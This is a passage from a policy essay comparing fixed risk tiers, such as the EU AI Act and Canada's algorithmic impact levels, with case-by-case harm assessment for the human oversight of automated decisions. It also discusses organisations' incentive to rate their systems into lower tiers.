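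California also offers an alternative to involving a person in every decision. A business generally doesn't have to let people opt out if they can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For an employer with thousands of applicants, offering appeals will usually be cheaper.

### Fixed tiers or case-by-case assessment

With fixed tiers, a company can find out what the law requires of a system before spending money on it. A developer of credit-scoring software can see in the AI Act that its product is high-risk, and include the controls a human overseer will need. Under PDPC's matrix, it would have to guess how each bank will rate the harm. Fixed tiers also help the people affected. A rejected job applicant can check whether recruitment software is on a public list, but she can't easily challenge an employer's private judgment that rejecting her did little harm.

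Tiers are also less vulnerable to self-interest. A lender that counts only its own losses may drop a worthwhile review. If the law requires a person to oversee lending decisions, the lender can't so easily avoid that duty by choosing which losses to count. A tier can also protect a hearing that people believe they have a right to, even if a calculation of costs might not justify it.

Risk tiers make the rules predictable, but they often fit individual cases badly. The AI Act treats ranking job applicants as high-risk whether they are applying for a weekend job handing out leaflets or a career in medicine, though a wrong rejection matters far more in the second case. The Act partly addresses this by requiring oversight in proportion to the risks, but the other requirements for high-risk systems still apply to both.

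A list also has gaps. The creditworthiness entry in Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud system that wrongly freezes a customer's account could hurt her more than being refused a loan would, but it isn't high-risk under that entry. A food shop's recommendation system isn't on the list, even if it recommends nuts to people with nut allergies. A company that assessed only listed uses would miss both harms. Lawmakers can add to the list, but usually only after someone has noticed a problem.

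Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Level III, whether or not officers improve on the system. If officers catch few errors and override many correct outputs, the requirement makes decisions worse. The department should then improve the review or stop using the system, rather than let the system decide alone, which the directive forbids anyway.

#### The incentive to classify downwards

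Moving a system down a tier can save a lot of money, so organisations have a reason to understate its harm. Case-by-case assessment has this problem too, and it may be worse there because often no one outside the company sees the rating. But with tiers, the incentive is strongest just above a border. If a company pays for review in proportion to harm, understating the harm slightly saves only a little. A Canadian department with a raw score of 86 can avoid the requirement that a person make the final decision by removing one or two points, and the questions about impact are worth a maximum of 2.6 points each on average. Under the directive as it stood before June 2025, the department also would not have needed its deputy head's approval for the system.

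This can happen without anyone lying, because many of the questions require judgement and a team that wants to launch its system will tend to settle doubtful ones in its own favour. Even assessors with no stake in the result disagree about how severe a harm is, so a team can easily find a defensible answer that suits it.

It is hard to tell from the ratings alone how often organisations do this. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the questionnaire, covers a machine-learning tool that helps manage claims officers' workload. The tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. At that level, the department didn't have to get a peer review or notify clients.

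The rating may be right, since arranging officers' work is less serious than refusing a claim, and officers recalculate a file if the client asks about it. But a tool that moves some claims forward can leave others waiting, and a client who doesn't know about the tool has less reason to ask. A single self-rating can't show whether the department rated its system too leniently. To find out, someone independent would have to answer the same questions about a random sample of systems and compare the levels. If the independent ratings were usually higher, and most of the differences occurred just below the border between Levels II and III, that would be good evidence that systems were being classified downward.

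Because Canada requires publication, outsiders can make such a comparison, at least for the answers they can check. PDPC asks companies to record their reasoning but doesn't require them to publish it. A regulator could go further and re-rate a sample of systems every year, as the United States does with food benefits. It would learn most from systems just below a tier boundary and from those whose owners claimed an exemption.

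#### Using both methods

A company can treat the legal tier as a fixed minimum and use its own assessment to decide what to do above it. For example, an employer in the EU could accept that its recruitment software is high-risk and estimate which wrong rejections do the most harm and how well its recruiters catch them. The recruiters would then review every rejection for jobs where the loss is greatest and a random sample of the rest. Data protection law might still require more review than this, because applicants outside the sample would get no human involvement.

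The company should still assess systems in the lowest tier or outside the tiers. The AI Act doesn't require the food shop to have anyone oversee its recommendations, but the shop knows more about its customers' allergies than legislators do. If its assessment finds a serious risk, the shop shouldn't ignore it just because the law doesn't require oversight.

If the law puts a system in a high tier but the company's own assessment finds little harm, the company must still follow the law, and it should keep the evidence. Regulators need to know which uses they have rated too severely, and companies with good records are in the best position to tell them. Those records should include the harm to people outside the company and the results of tests on its reviewers. Otherwise, the regulator can't tell whether the system is safe or the company just wants to spend less on checking it.
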